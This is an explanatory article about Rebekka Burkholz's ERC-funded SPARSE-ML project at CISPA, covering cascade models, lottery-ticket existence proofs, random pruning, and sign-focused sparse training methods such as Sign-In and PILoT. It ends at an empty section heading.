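# SPARSE-ML: Rebekka Burkholz's ERC project and her group's research on sparse machine learning

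## The grant, its aims and the group behind it

SPARSE-ML is a research project on small neural networks, led by Rebekka Burkholz at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, a German research institute in Saarbrücken and St. Ingbert. The European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funding body for frontier research, funds it with a Starting Grant of 1.5 million euros over five years. The project aims to train networks with few connections, so that a laboratory with modest computers and little data can build useful models. It also aims to work out mathematically when such training can succeed.

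### Weights, training and sparsity

A neural network consists of simple units, the neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes the numbers that the previous layer puts out, multiplies each of them by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function φ:

output = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A common choice for φ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a neuron has no bias and receives the inputs 1 and 2. With weights 0.5 and −0.1, the sum is 0.3, which the neuron outputs unchanged. If the second weight were −0.4, the sum would be −0.3 and the output zero.

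A network's weights start as random numbers. Burkholz and Dubatovka (2018) explain in *Initialization of ReLUs for Dynamical Isometry* that a badly chosen scale for these numbers makes signals fade or explode as they pass through many layers. The training algorithm then feeds the network examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times.

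In a dense network, every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, so two neighboring layers of 1,000 neurons each have a million weights between them. Sparsity is the fraction of weights fixed at zero. At 90% sparsity, 100,000 of the million weights remain. A mask of ones and zeros records which weights are kept, and pruning means removing weights before, during or after training.

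Pruning works well because most large networks are overparameterized, meaning that they have many more weights than they need to represent the solution. The extra weights still help during training because they provide many routes to a good solution. A network just large enough to represent that solution often fails to reach it from a random start, which causes most of the difficulty in sparse training.

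Methods differ in when they fix the mask. Pruning at initialization fixes it before the first training step. This saves the most computation because the network is small throughout training, but the method has very little information for choosing which weights to keep. Dense-to-sparse training uses a dense network at some stage, typically by training it, deleting the smallest weights and training the rest further. The final model is small, but the procedure still requires training a large one. Dynamic sparse training keeps the number of weights low throughout and regularly drops some connections and adds others, so it can correct early mistakes in the mask.

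The number of remaining weights is only a rough guide to the computing resources a network needs. Ordinary graphics processors work best on full blocks of numbers, so zeros scattered irregularly through a layer may save memory without saving much time.

### What the project sets out to do

Burkholz's group, the Relational Machine Learning Lab, dates the award to 5 September 2023 on its *News* page. The project's official title is *Cascade Processes for Sparse Machine Learning*, and its grant number in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results, is 101116395. CISPA's announcement and project page give no start or end date for the five-year project, so the award date is the most reliable date for separating earlier work from later work.

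According to CISPA's *SPARSE-ML* page, most successes of deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) come from ever larger networks and data sets. Only a few laboratories can afford these, and the need for so much data rules out deep learning for many problems in biomedicine, economics and the natural sciences. The project aims to develop models that use computing power and data efficiently, are robust to noise, and can give insight into the problem they are applied to.

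The project identifies two obstacles. The first is finding sparse structures that can be trained, which is a stricter requirement than being able to represent the solution. The second is the "de novo optimization of small-scale models", that is, training a small network from scratch without relying on a large one. For the second, the project proposes to replace the hidden benefits of overparameterization with better starting values for the weights, regularization (an added term in the training objective that favors a certain kind of solution), and reparameterization (writing each weight as a combination of other numbers and training those instead).

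When the grant was announced, Burkholz said in Eva Michely's *Artificial neural networks can be more efficient*, published by CISPA, that "simply pruning existing neural network architectures is not enough". Pruning a dense network after training makes it cheap to run, but doesn't remove the expense of training it, which is what keeps small laboratories out.

Her public case for the project centers on that expense. She told Michely that university research cannot match the large companies' resources, and that she wants a situation in which "everyone has a chance to contribute to such an important technology". She also hopes that people will one day be able to develop such models on their own devices. In June 2025 she discussed the subject on the German internet radio station detektor.fm, in an interview titled "Demokratie statt Datenmonopol" (democracy instead of data monopoly). According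 to the station's summary, which the lab's *Outreach* page reproduces, small models are a way to depend less on the technology giants and may even be better.

Lower training costs would make machine learning more accessible, but it is unclear who would gain most, because large companies could also use these methods and spend the savings on larger models. The case for access is stronger where data is scarce, as in much of biomedicine, because a bigger computing budget does not supply the missing examples. Burkholz mentions cancer research as a promising field, and she plans to test in biomedicine whether small models can combine several advantages. She expects that a single model may not be able to have all of them.

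### Cascades, from failing banks to neurons

The "cascade processes" in the official title come from Burkholz's earlier research on systemic risk, the danger that one failure in a connected system causes much of the rest to fail. Her doctoral thesis at ETH Zurich studied this risk in general models and in food trade networks.

In a cascade model, a node fails once the load from its failed neighbors reaches a threshold. For example, a node could be a bank that has lent 4 million euros to bank A, 5 million to B and 3 million to C, and that fails once its losses reach 8 million. If A fails, the bank loses 4 million and survives. If B fails as well, the loss reaches 9 million, the bank fails, and its own creditors take losses in the next round.

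The bank's arithmetic is the same as that of a neuron with weights 4, 5 and 3 and a bias of −8. Its input is 1 for each failed borrower and 0 for each sound one, and φ returns 1 for any sum of zero or more and 0 otherwise. If only A fails, the sum is −4 and the neuron outputs 0. If A and B both fail, the sum is 1 and the neuron outputs 1.

Modern networks differ from this picture in that their neurons usually output graded values instead of a yes or no, their weights can be negative, and in the simplest designs signals travel in only one direction, so that each layer corresponds to one round of the cascade. These differences don't invalidate the comparison. *A framework for cascade size calculations on random networks* (Burkholz and Schweitzer, 2017) presents a general model in which a node's state can be any real number and a link can carry load one way, and it already mentions deep learning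 architectures as systems with a similar mechanism.

A computer can easily trace a cascade of failures through one known network, but predicting how far failures spread in a whole class of networks is a theoretical problem. Burkholz worked on this problem for financial networks during her doctoral years. *How Damage Diversification Can Reduce Systemic Risk* (Burkholz, Garas and Schweitzer, 2015) derives a formula for the average cascade size when links carry different weights, and uses it to compare two policies. Under the classical policy, each institution splits its possible losses among many partners, which also ties the system more closely together. Under the paper's alternative, institutions spread out the losses that each would impose on others.

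The 2017 framework also covers cascades in which the load passed on depends on what has happened before. Its main example comes from the study of fracture, where a breaking fiber transfers its entire load to its intact neighbors. The calculation applies to random networks with a given distribution of connections, in the limit of infinite size. In that limit, short loops are so rare that the network around any node looks like a branching tree, and the loads arriving from different neighbors are statistically independent. Convolution, the standard operation for sums of independent random quantities, therefore gives the probability distribution of a node's total load. Comparing that distribution with the distribution of thresholds gives the probability that a node fails, which in an infinitely large network equals the fraction of failed nodes. This result determines the distribution of loads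 for the next round, and the procedure repeats.

Burkholz and Schweitzer checked the method against simulations of 500 random networks with 100,000 nodes each and found perfect agreement. The calculation usually took less than a minute, while the simulations often took hours. The method does not cover networks with many tight clusters or systems that reroute load along shortest paths. The paper is dated January 2017, eight months after the doctorate ended, which fits Burkholz's recollection that the discovery came toward the end of it.

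A year later she and Alina Dubatovka applied the same approach to neural networks. Earlier theory had mostly assumed infinitely wide layers and tracked only the average strength of a signal. Burkholz and Dubatovka computed how the signal's full distribution changes from layer to layer in fully connected networks with finite width and random weights. With the usual initial values for ReLU networks, the average strength stays constant, but the distribution becomes more skewed with depth. They designed a different initialization that did better than the usual one on two standard datasets of small images.

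A randomly pruned network is literally a random graph, so the mathematics of cascades clearly applies at the start of training, when the weights are independent random numbers. Training destroys that independence because it adjusts all the weights together to fit the same data. CISPA nevertheless describes the link to cascades as the insight behind the project's "fundamental innovations", and expects it to lead to new methods of initialization, regularization and reparameterization. Of these, the existing theory applies most directly to initialization.

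### Robustness and the word "trustworthy"

"Trustworthy" is a loose label for several properties that the project's texts discuss separately, and the word appears in neither the project page nor the 2023 announcement. CISPA explicitly promises only one of these properties, robustness to noise, which means that random disturbances of the data should do little harm. Burkholz told Michely that earlier research had already found compressed models to be more robust to noise and better at applying what they have learned to new domains.

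The project addresses fairness, adversarial robustness and interpretability less directly. Adversarial robustness is resistance to disturbances chosen by an attacker, which is a harder test than random noise. According to the project page, the size of current models creates computational difficulties for algorithms that address these three issues. Checking a smaller model for unfairness or training it against attacks would take less computation, but removing weights does not necessarily make a model fair or hard to attack.

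The group describes more ambitious aims for its work as a whole, which includes subjects outside the grant's two named challenges. CISPA's *Relational Machine Learning Group* page lists vulnerability to adversarial attacks among the shortcomings of deep learning that the group wants to address, and the lab's *Open positions* page also describes today's models as difficult to interpret.

### The group and its research

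Burkholz studied mathematics and physics in Darmstadt and did her doctorate at ETH Zurich from 2013 to 2016. She stayed there as a postdoctoral researcher, then moved in 2019 to Harvard's school of public health, where she worked on gene regulation with the biostatistician John Quackenbush. CISPA appointed her to a tenure-track post in 2021 and gave her tenure in May 2025.

Advait Gadhikar, whose doctoral work concerns sparsity and lottery tickets (small trainable parts of large random networks), was in the group before the award and submitted his thesis in March 2026. CISPA also lists Tom Jacobs, Celia Rubio-Madrigal and Rohan Jain as PhD students. Jacobs and Jain publish on sparse training, and Rubio-Madrigal publishes mainly on learning from graphs. Chao Zhou, a postdoctoral researcher, joined in July 2024, as did Dong Sun and Rahul Nittala. Sun and Nittala wrote *Robustness of Mixtures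 of Experts to Feature Noise* (2026) with Burkholz. Mixtures of experts are networks in which a router activates only a few of several subnetworks for each input.

The publication lists of Burkholz and CISPA show how much of the research was under way before the ERC's decision.

| Period | Strand of research | Relation to the award |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2021 | Failure cascades in financial, trade and other networks | Before |
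| 2018–2019 | Starting values for dense networks | Before |
| 2021–2022 | Proofs about lottery tickets | Before |
| July 2023 | Random pruning as a starting point for sparse training | Six weeks before |
| 2024 | Masks and weight signs; pruning of gene regulation models | After |
| 2025 | Reparameterization and regularization for sparse training | After |
| 2026 | Optimizers for sparse networks; mixtures of experts under noise | After |

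Burkholz's research also covers graph neural networks, which learn from data about connected objects. This work, too, began before the award; in 2021 she co-wrote a paper that applied such networks to glycans, the sugar chains found on cells. Papers dated after the award are not necessarily products of the grant. CORDIS lists only one publication under the grant, the one on gene regulation models, while the Relational Machine Learning Lab credits the grant with supporting its research in general.

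## Which sparse networks exist and how they can be found

SPARSE-ML's first obstacle is finding a sparse structure that can be trained. A large network may contain a good one that no one can locate without heavy computation. Before the award, Burkholz worked mostly on whether such structures exist, the question on which mathematics has made the most progress.

### The lottery ticket hypothesis and its strong form

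A pruned network usually does worse when it is trained again from new random weights. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a dense network, deleted the smallest weights, and reset each remaining weight to its value before training. The small network then learned as well as the dense one.

They hypothesized that a randomly initialized dense network contains a much smaller subnetwork, called a lottery ticket, that, when trained alone from its original starting weights, matches the whole network's test accuracy in no more steps. Formally, suppose the dense network has starting weights θ₀ and reaches accuracy a after j steps. The hypothesis is that some mask m, with far fewer ones than θ₀ has weights, gives a network m⊙θ₀ (each weight times its mask entry) that reaches accuracy a′ ≥ a after j′ ≤ j steps.

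In experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Frankle and Carbin started with a network of 266,000 weights and repeatedly trained, pruned and reset it, a procedure known as iterative magnitude pruning. A ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation error 38% earlier than the dense network. When they kept the mask but drew new random weights, the small network learned more slowly than the dense one and soon lost accuracy as pruning went on. A lottery ticket therefore depends on its initial weights as well as its mask. Iterative magnitude pruning takes a lot of computation because it trains the large network repeatedly.

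According to the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, a random network contains subnetworks that perform well without any changes to their weights. Fischer and Burkholz (2021), in *Plant 'n' Seek*, trace this conjecture to Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues, who proposed it in 2020. Learning then consists only of choosing the mask, which determines which weights to keep. The usual search algorithm, edge-popup, gives every weight a score and trains the scores. This takes slightly more computation than ordinary training, according to Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2024) in *Partial Search in a Frozen Network is Enough*.

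### Building a network out of random weights

Most existence proofs concern strong lottery tickets, which are easier to analyze because they involve no training. The proofs start from a small network that already solves the task, called the target, and a larger network with random weights, called the source. They show that deleting weights from the source can leave a subnetwork with almost the same outputs as the target.

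Suppose that one weight of the target is 0.37, and that the source offers the random weights 0.62, −0.81, 0.15, −0.27 and 0.94. Keeping only 0.62 and −0.27 gives a sum of 0.35, which is off by 0.02. Five numbers have 32 subsets, 15 have 32,768 and 20 have more than a million. Each extra random weight doubles the number of available sums, so high precision is cheap. A theorem by George Lueker from 1998 makes this exact. For random numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1, a subset within ε of the desired value exists with probability at least 1 − δ if the number m of random weights satisfies

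m ≥ C · log(1/min{δ, ε})

where C is a constant. Making the approximation ten times more precise adds a fixed number of random weights instead of multiplying their number by ten.

Pruning can select the subset only if several source neurons carry copies of the same signal x. If two of them connect to the next neuron with weights 0.62 and −0.27, that neuron receives 0.35x. Earlier proofs created these copies by adding a layer for every layer of the target and pruning it so that each of its neurons kept a single input. A ReLU φ blocks negative values, so these proofs use pairs of neurons and the identity x = φ(x) − φ(−x). They therefore require a source with 2L layers for a target with L layers.

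Burkholz (2022), in *Most Activation Functions Can Win the Lottery Without Excessive Depth*, reduced this to L + 1. Her construction builds several copies of each target neuron directly, and the copies supply the sums for the next layer. Only the network's inputs, which arrive once each, still need an extra layer. She also calculated how small the error in each weight must be, since errors can grow from layer to layer. For suitable targets, the required width of a source layer is roughly

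source width ≥ C · target width · log(target width · L / min{δ, ε})

The first existence proof, from 2020, required a width that grew with the fifth power of the target network's width unless the target was sparse.

The same paper extends the result beyond ReLUs. Close to zero, the function φ in the first layer must be roughly a straight line or two straight pieces, as most common functions are. Later layers can use almost any continuous function. In *Convolutional and Residual Networks Provably Contain Lottery Tickets* (2022), Burkholz covered networks that slide small filters across an image and networks in which signals can skip layers. This result needs more width for the same precision and does not cover some functions, such as the sigmoid. She and three co-authors also studied universal tickets and proved that one ticket can transfer to related tasks.

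The subnetworks in these proofs are small compared with the source network but not with the target. In Burkholz's MNIST experiment, the target had 18,600 weights and an accuracy of 97.99%. The construction with double depth produced a strong ticket with 119,200 weights and 97.96% accuracy, and the one with a single extra layer produced a ticket with 1.1 million weights and 97.78% accuracy. The shallower construction can need fewer weights if making the target deeper also makes it much sparser. On a task with circular class boundaries, it needed about 18,900 weights, against 98,400 for the other. Burkholz obtained the MNIST target by iterative magnitude pruning, which involves training a dense network, so the construction rebuilds a known solution from random weights rather than discovering a new one.

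### Testing pruning algorithms on a hidden solution

When a pruning algorithm stops working at 95% sparsity, the reason may be that no sparser ticket exists or that the algorithm missed it. To distinguish these cases, Fischer and Burkholz hid a known solution in a random network. They built a very sparse network by hand, then searched the random network layer by layer for the neurons most similar to the solution's. They overwrote these neurons' weights with the solution's weights, rescaled so that their size would not make them stand out.

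They designed three small tasks: reproducing a single ReLU, telling which of four rings a point lies in ("Circle"), and mapping a number to a point on a spiral ("Helix"). The main experiments used networks of depth 5 with 100 neurons per layer. The comparison included random pruning, magnitude pruning, and three methods for pruning at initialization. SNIP estimates how much each weight affects the training error, GraSP also uses the curvature of that error, and SynFlow scores the weights by how they carry signals through the network, without using any data.

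With a single round of pruning before training, all the methods found trainable tickets for the ReLU and Circle tasks at up to about 90% sparsity. At 99% they all failed, often because they had deleted an entire layer. On Helix they failed at every sparsity level. Ten rounds of training, pruning and resetting helped considerably. SynFlow then found a trainable ticket for Circle as sparse as the planted one. On the two regression tasks, ReLU and Helix, the methods found none beyond about 90% sparsity.

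Strong tickets were harder to find. Only edge-popup found any, and only for Circle, where it kept half of the weights. Fischer and Burkholz modified it to prune gradually, which reduced the share of weights it kept to 10%, still well above the share in the planted ticket. They also planted a trained ticket with 1% of the weights in VGG16, a standard image-recognition network, and edge-popup did not find that ticket either.

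Fischer and Burkholz conclude that the limits probably lie in the algorithms. However, planting alters the random network, so an algorithm's failure to find a Circle or Helix ticket does not prove that an unaltered network would contain one as sparse. The ReLU task, where the algorithms also missed the sparsest solution, is better evidence. Any path of positive weights through the network computes a ReLU, up to scale, and a random path of five weights has a 1 in 32 chance of being all positive. With 100 neurons per layer, such a path almost certainly exists without planting, although the experimenters did set its biases to zero.

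### What random pruning costs in width

Random pruning uses no information about the weights or the data, yet at moderate sparsity it often competes with far more expensive methods. Gadhikar, Mukherjee and Burkholz (2022), in *Why Random Pruning Is All We Need to Start Sparse*, explain this by counting spare connections. Suppose that a network needs a link from a certain signal to a certain neuron, and that n copies of the signal are available. At sparsity s, pruning removes all n candidate links with probability sⁿ. To keep this probability below δ, the network needs

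n ≥ log(1/δ) / log(1/s)

For a 99% chance that at least one link survives, n must be 7 at 50% sparsity, 44 at 90% and 459 at 99%.

A whole network needs many such links at once, so each one must be safer than 99%. The theorem of Gadhikar and colleagues gives the factor q by which a source layer must be wider than the corresponding target layer:

q ≥ log(L · m · q′ / δ) / log(1/s)

Here L is the target's depth, m is the number of weights in its next layer, and q′ is the next layer's widening factor, which is 1 at the output. Only the mask is random in this theorem. The surviving weights can take any value, so training still has to find them. For a target with 128 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, the table shows the width the formula gives for securing all the links to the outputs with an allowed failure probability δ of 0.1%.

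| Sparsity | Candidates for one link (99% chance) | Hidden neurons needed in place of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 2,816 |
| 90% | 44 | 18,048 |
| 99% | 459 | 188,032 |

Gadhikar and colleagues also proved a lower bound showing that, for some simple targets, every shallow random network needs the extra width factor 1/log(1/s). At high sparsity, halving the share of surviving weights roughly doubles the required width. Two neighboring layers that both double in width have four times as many possible links, so even with half the share surviving, the network needed for this guarantee has about twice as many weights in total.

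The experiments show a similar decline. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a randomly pruned VGG16 with about the same number of weights in each layer reached 93.2% accuracy at 90% sparsity, 89.3% at 99% and 68.7% at 99.9%. When every layer was instead pruned to the same sparsity, accuracy at 99.9% sparsity was 14.2%, little better than guessing.

More usefully, random pruning works as a first step. In ResNet18, another image-recognition network, iterative magnitude pruning from a dense start gave 91.39% accuracy at 99% sparsity. When Gadhikar and colleagues first removed 70% of the weights at random and then pruned the remainder, they obtained between 90.15% and 92.23%, depending on how they spread the weights over the layers. The search for strong tickets also did no worse when it started from a randomly pruned network. But such a search can only find tickets sparser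 than the starting mask, so Otsuka and colleagues also lock some random weights permanently into the ticket. This shrinks the search without forcing the result to be so sparse.

### Why a ticket can exist and still be hard to find

None of these proofs gives a way to choose the right mask with little compute. Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024) argue in *No Free Prune* that choosing it before training may be fundamentally infeasible. They start from an earlier comparison in which SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow performed barely better than random pruning and clearly worse than simple pruning after training.

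Their explanation is that a mask can itself store what a network has learned. They define an effective parameter count which, up to logarithmic factors, is

effective parameters = number of kept weights + I(mask; data)

The second term is the mutual information, the number of bits of information the mask contains about the training data. There are so many ways to keep 50,000 of a million weights that a mask could hold up to about 286,000 bits. If training shaped the mask, these bits count toward the network's capacity. A random mask contains no information about the data, so the network's capacity comes only from its 50,000 weights.

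Kumar and colleagues then prove a lower bound on the steepest rate at which a network's output changes with its input, for a network that fits n noisy examples, each with d input numbers, more closely than the noise level by a margin ε. Under certain assumptions about the data, this rate is at least of the order of ε · √(nd / effective parameters). If the network has few effective parameters, small changes in the input can therefore alter the output a great deal. Trying every possible mask on the data would eventually find a good ticket, but the chosen mask would then contain information about the data.

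In their experiments with small networks, masks from iterative magnitude pruning let a network memorize more noisy data than equally sparse masks chosen at initialization. They used memorization as an indirect measure because mutual information is practically impossible to compute except in tiny networks. The argument assumes that masks chosen before training contain little information, which is plausible but not part of the theorem. The theorem also does not cover large language models that see each example only once and so do not fit the noise.

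The result sets a limit on information, but it does not show that only a dense network can supply that information. The experiments of Gadhikar and colleagues are compatible with it. They start with a random mask, which contains no information about the data, and later rounds of training and pruning add the missing information to a network that was never dense.

### Masks in very wide networks

*The Graphon Limit Hypothesis* (Pham, Ta and colleagues, 2025), which Burkholz co-wrote and which credits the SPARSE-ML grant, studies how much structure masks chosen before training have. It considers the limit of infinite width, much as her cascade calculations used infinitely large networks. The paper gives each neuron in a layer a position between 0 and 1. A graphon is a function W(u, v) that gives the probability of a link between the neurons at positions u and v. The hypothesis is that, for a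 given architecture, sparsity and pruning method, the masks approach one fixed graphon in each layer as networks get wider.

They pruned networks of widths from 100 to 2,000, repeating each setting 100 times. They then sorted the neurons by their number of links and measured how densely each region of the mask was filled. The density was uniform for random pruning. SNIP and GraSP produced gradients, with more links between well-connected neurons, and SynFlow produced a sharply bounded block. As width grew, each method's pattern came closer to its own pattern at width 2,000. This is good evidence, though not proof, that the patterns are stable, and the experiments cover only fully connected networks with fixed masks.

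The pattern also affects training. In the theory of infinitely wide networks, the neural tangent kernel determines how fast a network learns different features of the data. Random pruning shrinks the kernel evenly, which slows learning without changing what the network learns first. SNIP and SynFlow concentrate the kernel on fewer directions, and on MNIST the networks they pruned reduced the training error faster in the first 200 steps. The theory does not yet show how to design better masks.

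Pham, Ta and Tran-Thanh, three of the paper's five authors, have since supplied part of the missing proof, without Burkholz. Their *Pruning at Initialisation through the lens of Graphon Limit* (2026) proves convergence for a network with one hidden layer, under regularity conditions. In their model, a link's score is the product of one number for the input, one for the neuron and a random factor. Magnitude pruning before training is equally likely to keep any link, as random pruning is, while SNIP and GraSP favor inputs with large values. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the million entries of a mask depend on only 2,000 numbers, apart from the random factors. This fits the assumption of Kumar and colleagues that such masks contain little information about the data.

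### Pruning the data instead of the network

The grant also funded work on pruning the input of graph neural networks. In these networks, each node of a data graph repeatedly combines its neighbors' information. Information from distant nodes gets lost at bottlenecks, and after many rounds different nodes can look alike. Adding links widens the bottlenecks but often makes the nodes look even more alike. *Spectral Graph Pruning Against Over-Squashing and Over-Smoothing* (Jamadandi, Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz, 2024) shows that deleting the right links can reduce both problems, just as closing a road can sometimes speed up traffic for everyone. The paper's algorithm deletes links whose removal is likely to increase the spectral gap, a number that is small when a graph has bottlenecks. On a dataset whose linked nodes often belong to different classes, deleting 20 links raised a five-layer network's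 accuracy from 70.3% to 77.5%, although adding 50 links worked equally well. The researchers also used the algorithm to look for lottery tickets. They pruned the graph without using the nodes' features or labels, and pruned the weights through the usual rounds of training. At similar sparsity, their method reached 69.3% accuracy on one citation network, compared with 68.5% for an established method, and 65.4% on another, compared with 66.5%.

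## How to train a network that is sparse from the start

A good mask is of little use if training cannot find the right values for the weights it keeps. This happened when Frankle and Carbin restarted their pruned network from new random weights. In a series of papers since 2024, most of which credit the SPARSE-ML grant, Burkholz's group traces much of this difficulty to whether each weight is positive or negative (its sign).

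### One neuron with the wrong signs

Gadhikar and Burkholz (2024), in *Masks, Signs, And Learning Rate Rewinding*, studied a minimal network in which the problem occurs. It has one input x, one hidden ReLU neuron, a weight v before the neuron and a weight a after it:

output = a · φ(vx)

The task is to reproduce φ(x), and any two positive weights a and v with a · v = 1 achieve this. The weights start at equal size with random signs, so there are four equally likely sign combinations. Training succeeds only if both start positive, so it fails three times out of four.

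If v is negative, the neuron responds only to negative inputs, for which the correct answer is zero. Training shrinks its output, but the neuron learns nothing about positive inputs. If v is positive and a is negative, the neuron responds to the right inputs with the wrong sign. Training pushes both weights toward zero, and they reach it together because they have equal magnitude. With both at zero, changing either one alone does not affect the output, so training stops.

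Giving the neuron several extra, irrelevant inputs fixes one of the failing cases. Whether the neuron responds to an example then depends on all its weights, so it responds to some examples with positive x even while v is negative. Training can then turn v positive, and pruning can remove the irrelevant inputs afterwards. Gadhikar and Burkholz prove that the sign of a does not change if the data are noise-free and the starting weights are small.

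This explains a difference between two pruning methods. Iterative magnitude pruning loses the corrected sign when it resets the weights. Learning rate rewinding, introduced in 2020, keeps the trained weights and restarts only the learning rate schedule, which sets the size of each training step. On the one-neuron task, bad signs make iterative magnitude pruning fail in three quarters of cases and learning rate rewinding fail in half.

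Gadhikar and Burkholz found a similar pattern in larger networks for image recognition. Learning rate rewinding changed most signs in the early rounds, while the network was still fairly dense, and then kept them. A variant of iterative magnitude pruning, which resets weights to values from early in training, kept switching signs. When the researchers gave this variant the mask and signs from learning rate rewinding, it performed as well as learning rate rewinding, even though it still reset the sizes of the weights. This result is better evidence than the count of sign changes because the researchers altered the signs and observed the effect.

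Repeating the learning rate schedule also helps when the mask is fixed. In *Cyclic Sparse Training*, Gadhikar, Nelaturu and Burkholz (2024) trained a network with a random mask on CIFAR-10 for as many cycles as learning rate rewinding uses. It reached 92.20% accuracy at 59% sparsity, compared with 92.00% for learning rate rewinding, but only 85.67% at 95% sparsity, compared with 89.06%. At high sparsity, they could match learning rate rewinding by pruning the repeatedly trained network once more and retraining it, which fits the weights and the mask to each other.

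### Signs matter more than sizes

In *Sign-In to the Lottery*, Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) tested the role of signs on a much larger problem. They trained ResNet50, an image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and took masks with 90% sparsity from three established methods. AC/DC alternates between dense and sparse phases of training. STR sets weights to zero when they fall below a learned threshold. RigL is a form of dynamic sparse training that drops small weights and adds connections where the gradient (the rate at which the error changes with a weight) is largest. The researchers then retrained the network with each mask from different starting weights.

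| Starting weights | AC/DC mask | RigL mask | STR mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned signs, random sizes | 74.88% | 73.74% | 73.77% |
| Learned sizes, random signs | 70.94% | 72.40% | 68.35% |
| Random signs and sizes | 70.60% | 71.89% | 68.38% |
| Original run of the method | 74.68% | 73.75% | 73.65% |

With the learned signs, each mask recovers the accuracy of the original run. Learned sizes improve accuracy over a random start by at most half a percentage point. Gadhikar and colleagues call it sign alignment when the signs suit the mask and the task. It arises early in training. For AC/DC, the signs were already good enough after 30 of 100 epochs (passes through the training data). Without its signs, the AC/DC mask does no better than a random mask, which reaches 71.56%.

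The experiment shows what information is missing, but not how to obtain it with little computation, because the signs came from runs that used dense training or dense gradients.

### Sign-In and its limits

Sign-In, the method proposed in the same paper, makes it easier for a weight to change sign. It replaces every kept weight θ by a product of two trained numbers:

θ = m · w

In small training steps, m changes in proportion to w times the gradient, and w in proportion to m times the gradient. The product therefore moves m² + w² times as fast as an ordinary weight would. With β = m² − w² as the inner scale, this factor is

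m² + w² = √(4θ² + β²)

If β is 0, the factor is zero at θ = 0, so the weight cannot change sign. If β is 1, the weight passes through zero at the ordinary speed and moves faster elsewhere.

Random noise in training shrinks β, and so does weight decay, a standard penalty that pulls weights toward zero. Sign-In therefore resets β to 1 at regular intervals for most of training, without changing the product. For example, it rewrites a weight of 0.9375 as 1.25 × 0.75. On ImageNet at 90% sparsity, a network with a random mask reached 71.83% accuracy with the product alone and 72.19% with the resets.

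For the one-neuron network, Gadhikar and colleagues prove that Sign-In fixes the case where a is negative and v is positive, if a has the larger inner scale. The weight a then moves faster than v and changes sign before v reaches zero. With n training examples, the probability of success is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, because the neuron learns nothing if all n inputs are negative.

If v starts negative, Sign-In still fails, and a theorem shows that every other rewriting of this kind fails too. To reach the solution, v would have to pass through zero, where the neuron outputs zero for every input and the gradients vanish. Writing a and v as smooth functions of other trained numbers only multiplies these gradients by more factors, so they remain zero, and no such rewriting can replace the extra inputs of an overparameterized network in this case.

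The theorem covers one neuron with one input, trained in infinitely small steps. Real training takes finite steps, which can jump across zero, and a larger network has other neurons that may do the same job. The theorem therefore does not rule out a better method for training sparse networks from scratch.

In simulations of the one-neuron task, with 100 runs for each case, extra inputs and Sign-In repaired different failures:

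| Method | Both positive | Only a negative | Only v negative | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sparse training | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Extra inputs | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Sign-In | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Extra inputs and Sign-In | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

When the weights a and v both start negative, Sign-In first flips a to positive, and the extra inputs then allow v to flip too. On a harder version of the task with only two inputs, the combination sometimes failed.

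The gain on ImageNet is modest. At 90% sparsity, Sign-In raised the accuracy of a random mask from 71.56% to 72.19%. AC/DC reaches 74.75%, so Sign-In closed about a fifth of the gap. It closed about an eighth at 80% sparsity and a sixth at 95%. Adding Sign-In to AC/DC made no difference at 90% sparsity (74.74%), although the one-neuron results suggest the two should complement each other. Sign-In also slightly lowered the accuracy of the STR mask, from 68.36% to 67.81%. Gadhikar and colleagues suspect the cause is the mask's very sparse early layers, since Sign-In mainly helps later layers to change signs.

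### Why the same product can favor zeros

Sign-In has to keep resetting the inner scale because the product otherwise drifts toward sparse solutions. Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to m² + w² to the training error. For a fixed product θ, this sum can be written as

m² + w² = (|m| − |w|)² + 2|θ|

When a weight θ is written as the product m × w, weight decay on the two factors penalizes m² + w². The smallest possible value of this sum is 2|θ|, which it takes when m and w are equally large. For a weight of 0.09, for example, the penalty is 0.82 if the factors are 0.9 and 0.1, but only 0.18 if both are 0.3. Ordinary weight decay on the factors thus acts as an L1 penalty, which is a penalty on the absolute size of their product.

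Ordinary weight decay applied directly to a weight θ penalizes θ² (an L2 penalty), so its pull weakens as the weight shrinks. An L1 penalty pulls equally hard at every size, so it can bring an unneeded weight to zero. Writing a weight as the product of two factors and applying ordinary decay to both is equivalent to an L1 penalty on the weight. In *Mask in the Mirror*, Jacobs and Burkholz (2024) credit this equivalence to Liu Ziyin and Zihao Wang, who used it in a pruning method called spred.

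In practice, spred works better than a direct L1 penalty, although both have the same minimum. Jacobs and Burkholz attribute the difference to implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to reach one kind of solution among many that fit the data equally well. They prove that the product's bias changes during training. While the inner scale is large compared with the weights, training favors solutions with a small sum of squares, which rely on many weights. As weight decay shrinks the inner scale, training increasingly favors a small sum of absolute values, and therefore few nonzero weights. The network can first learn the task with many weights and then rely mainly on the useful ones. They also prove that training reaches the solution favored by the final bias, but only for linear models with more weights than examples, which are much simpler than deep networks.

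The analysis also reveals a weakness of spred, which starts with m and w equally large. This makes the inner scale zero, so weights cannot change sign, at least in the limit of small steps. Jacobs and Burkholz's method, PILoT, starts with an inner scale of 1. It raises the weight decay while training accuracy improves and the network is not yet sparse enough, and lowers it in the second half of training. In a linear test with 40 examples and 100 weights, only five of which mattered, PILoT recovered the correct weights and spred did not.

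On ImageNet, PILoT was less accurate than STR near 80% sparsity (75.62% against 76.19%) but more accurate near 95% (71.30% against 70.40%). PILoT starts from a dense network, so it mainly reduces the resources needed to run the finished model.

### From HAM to HORST

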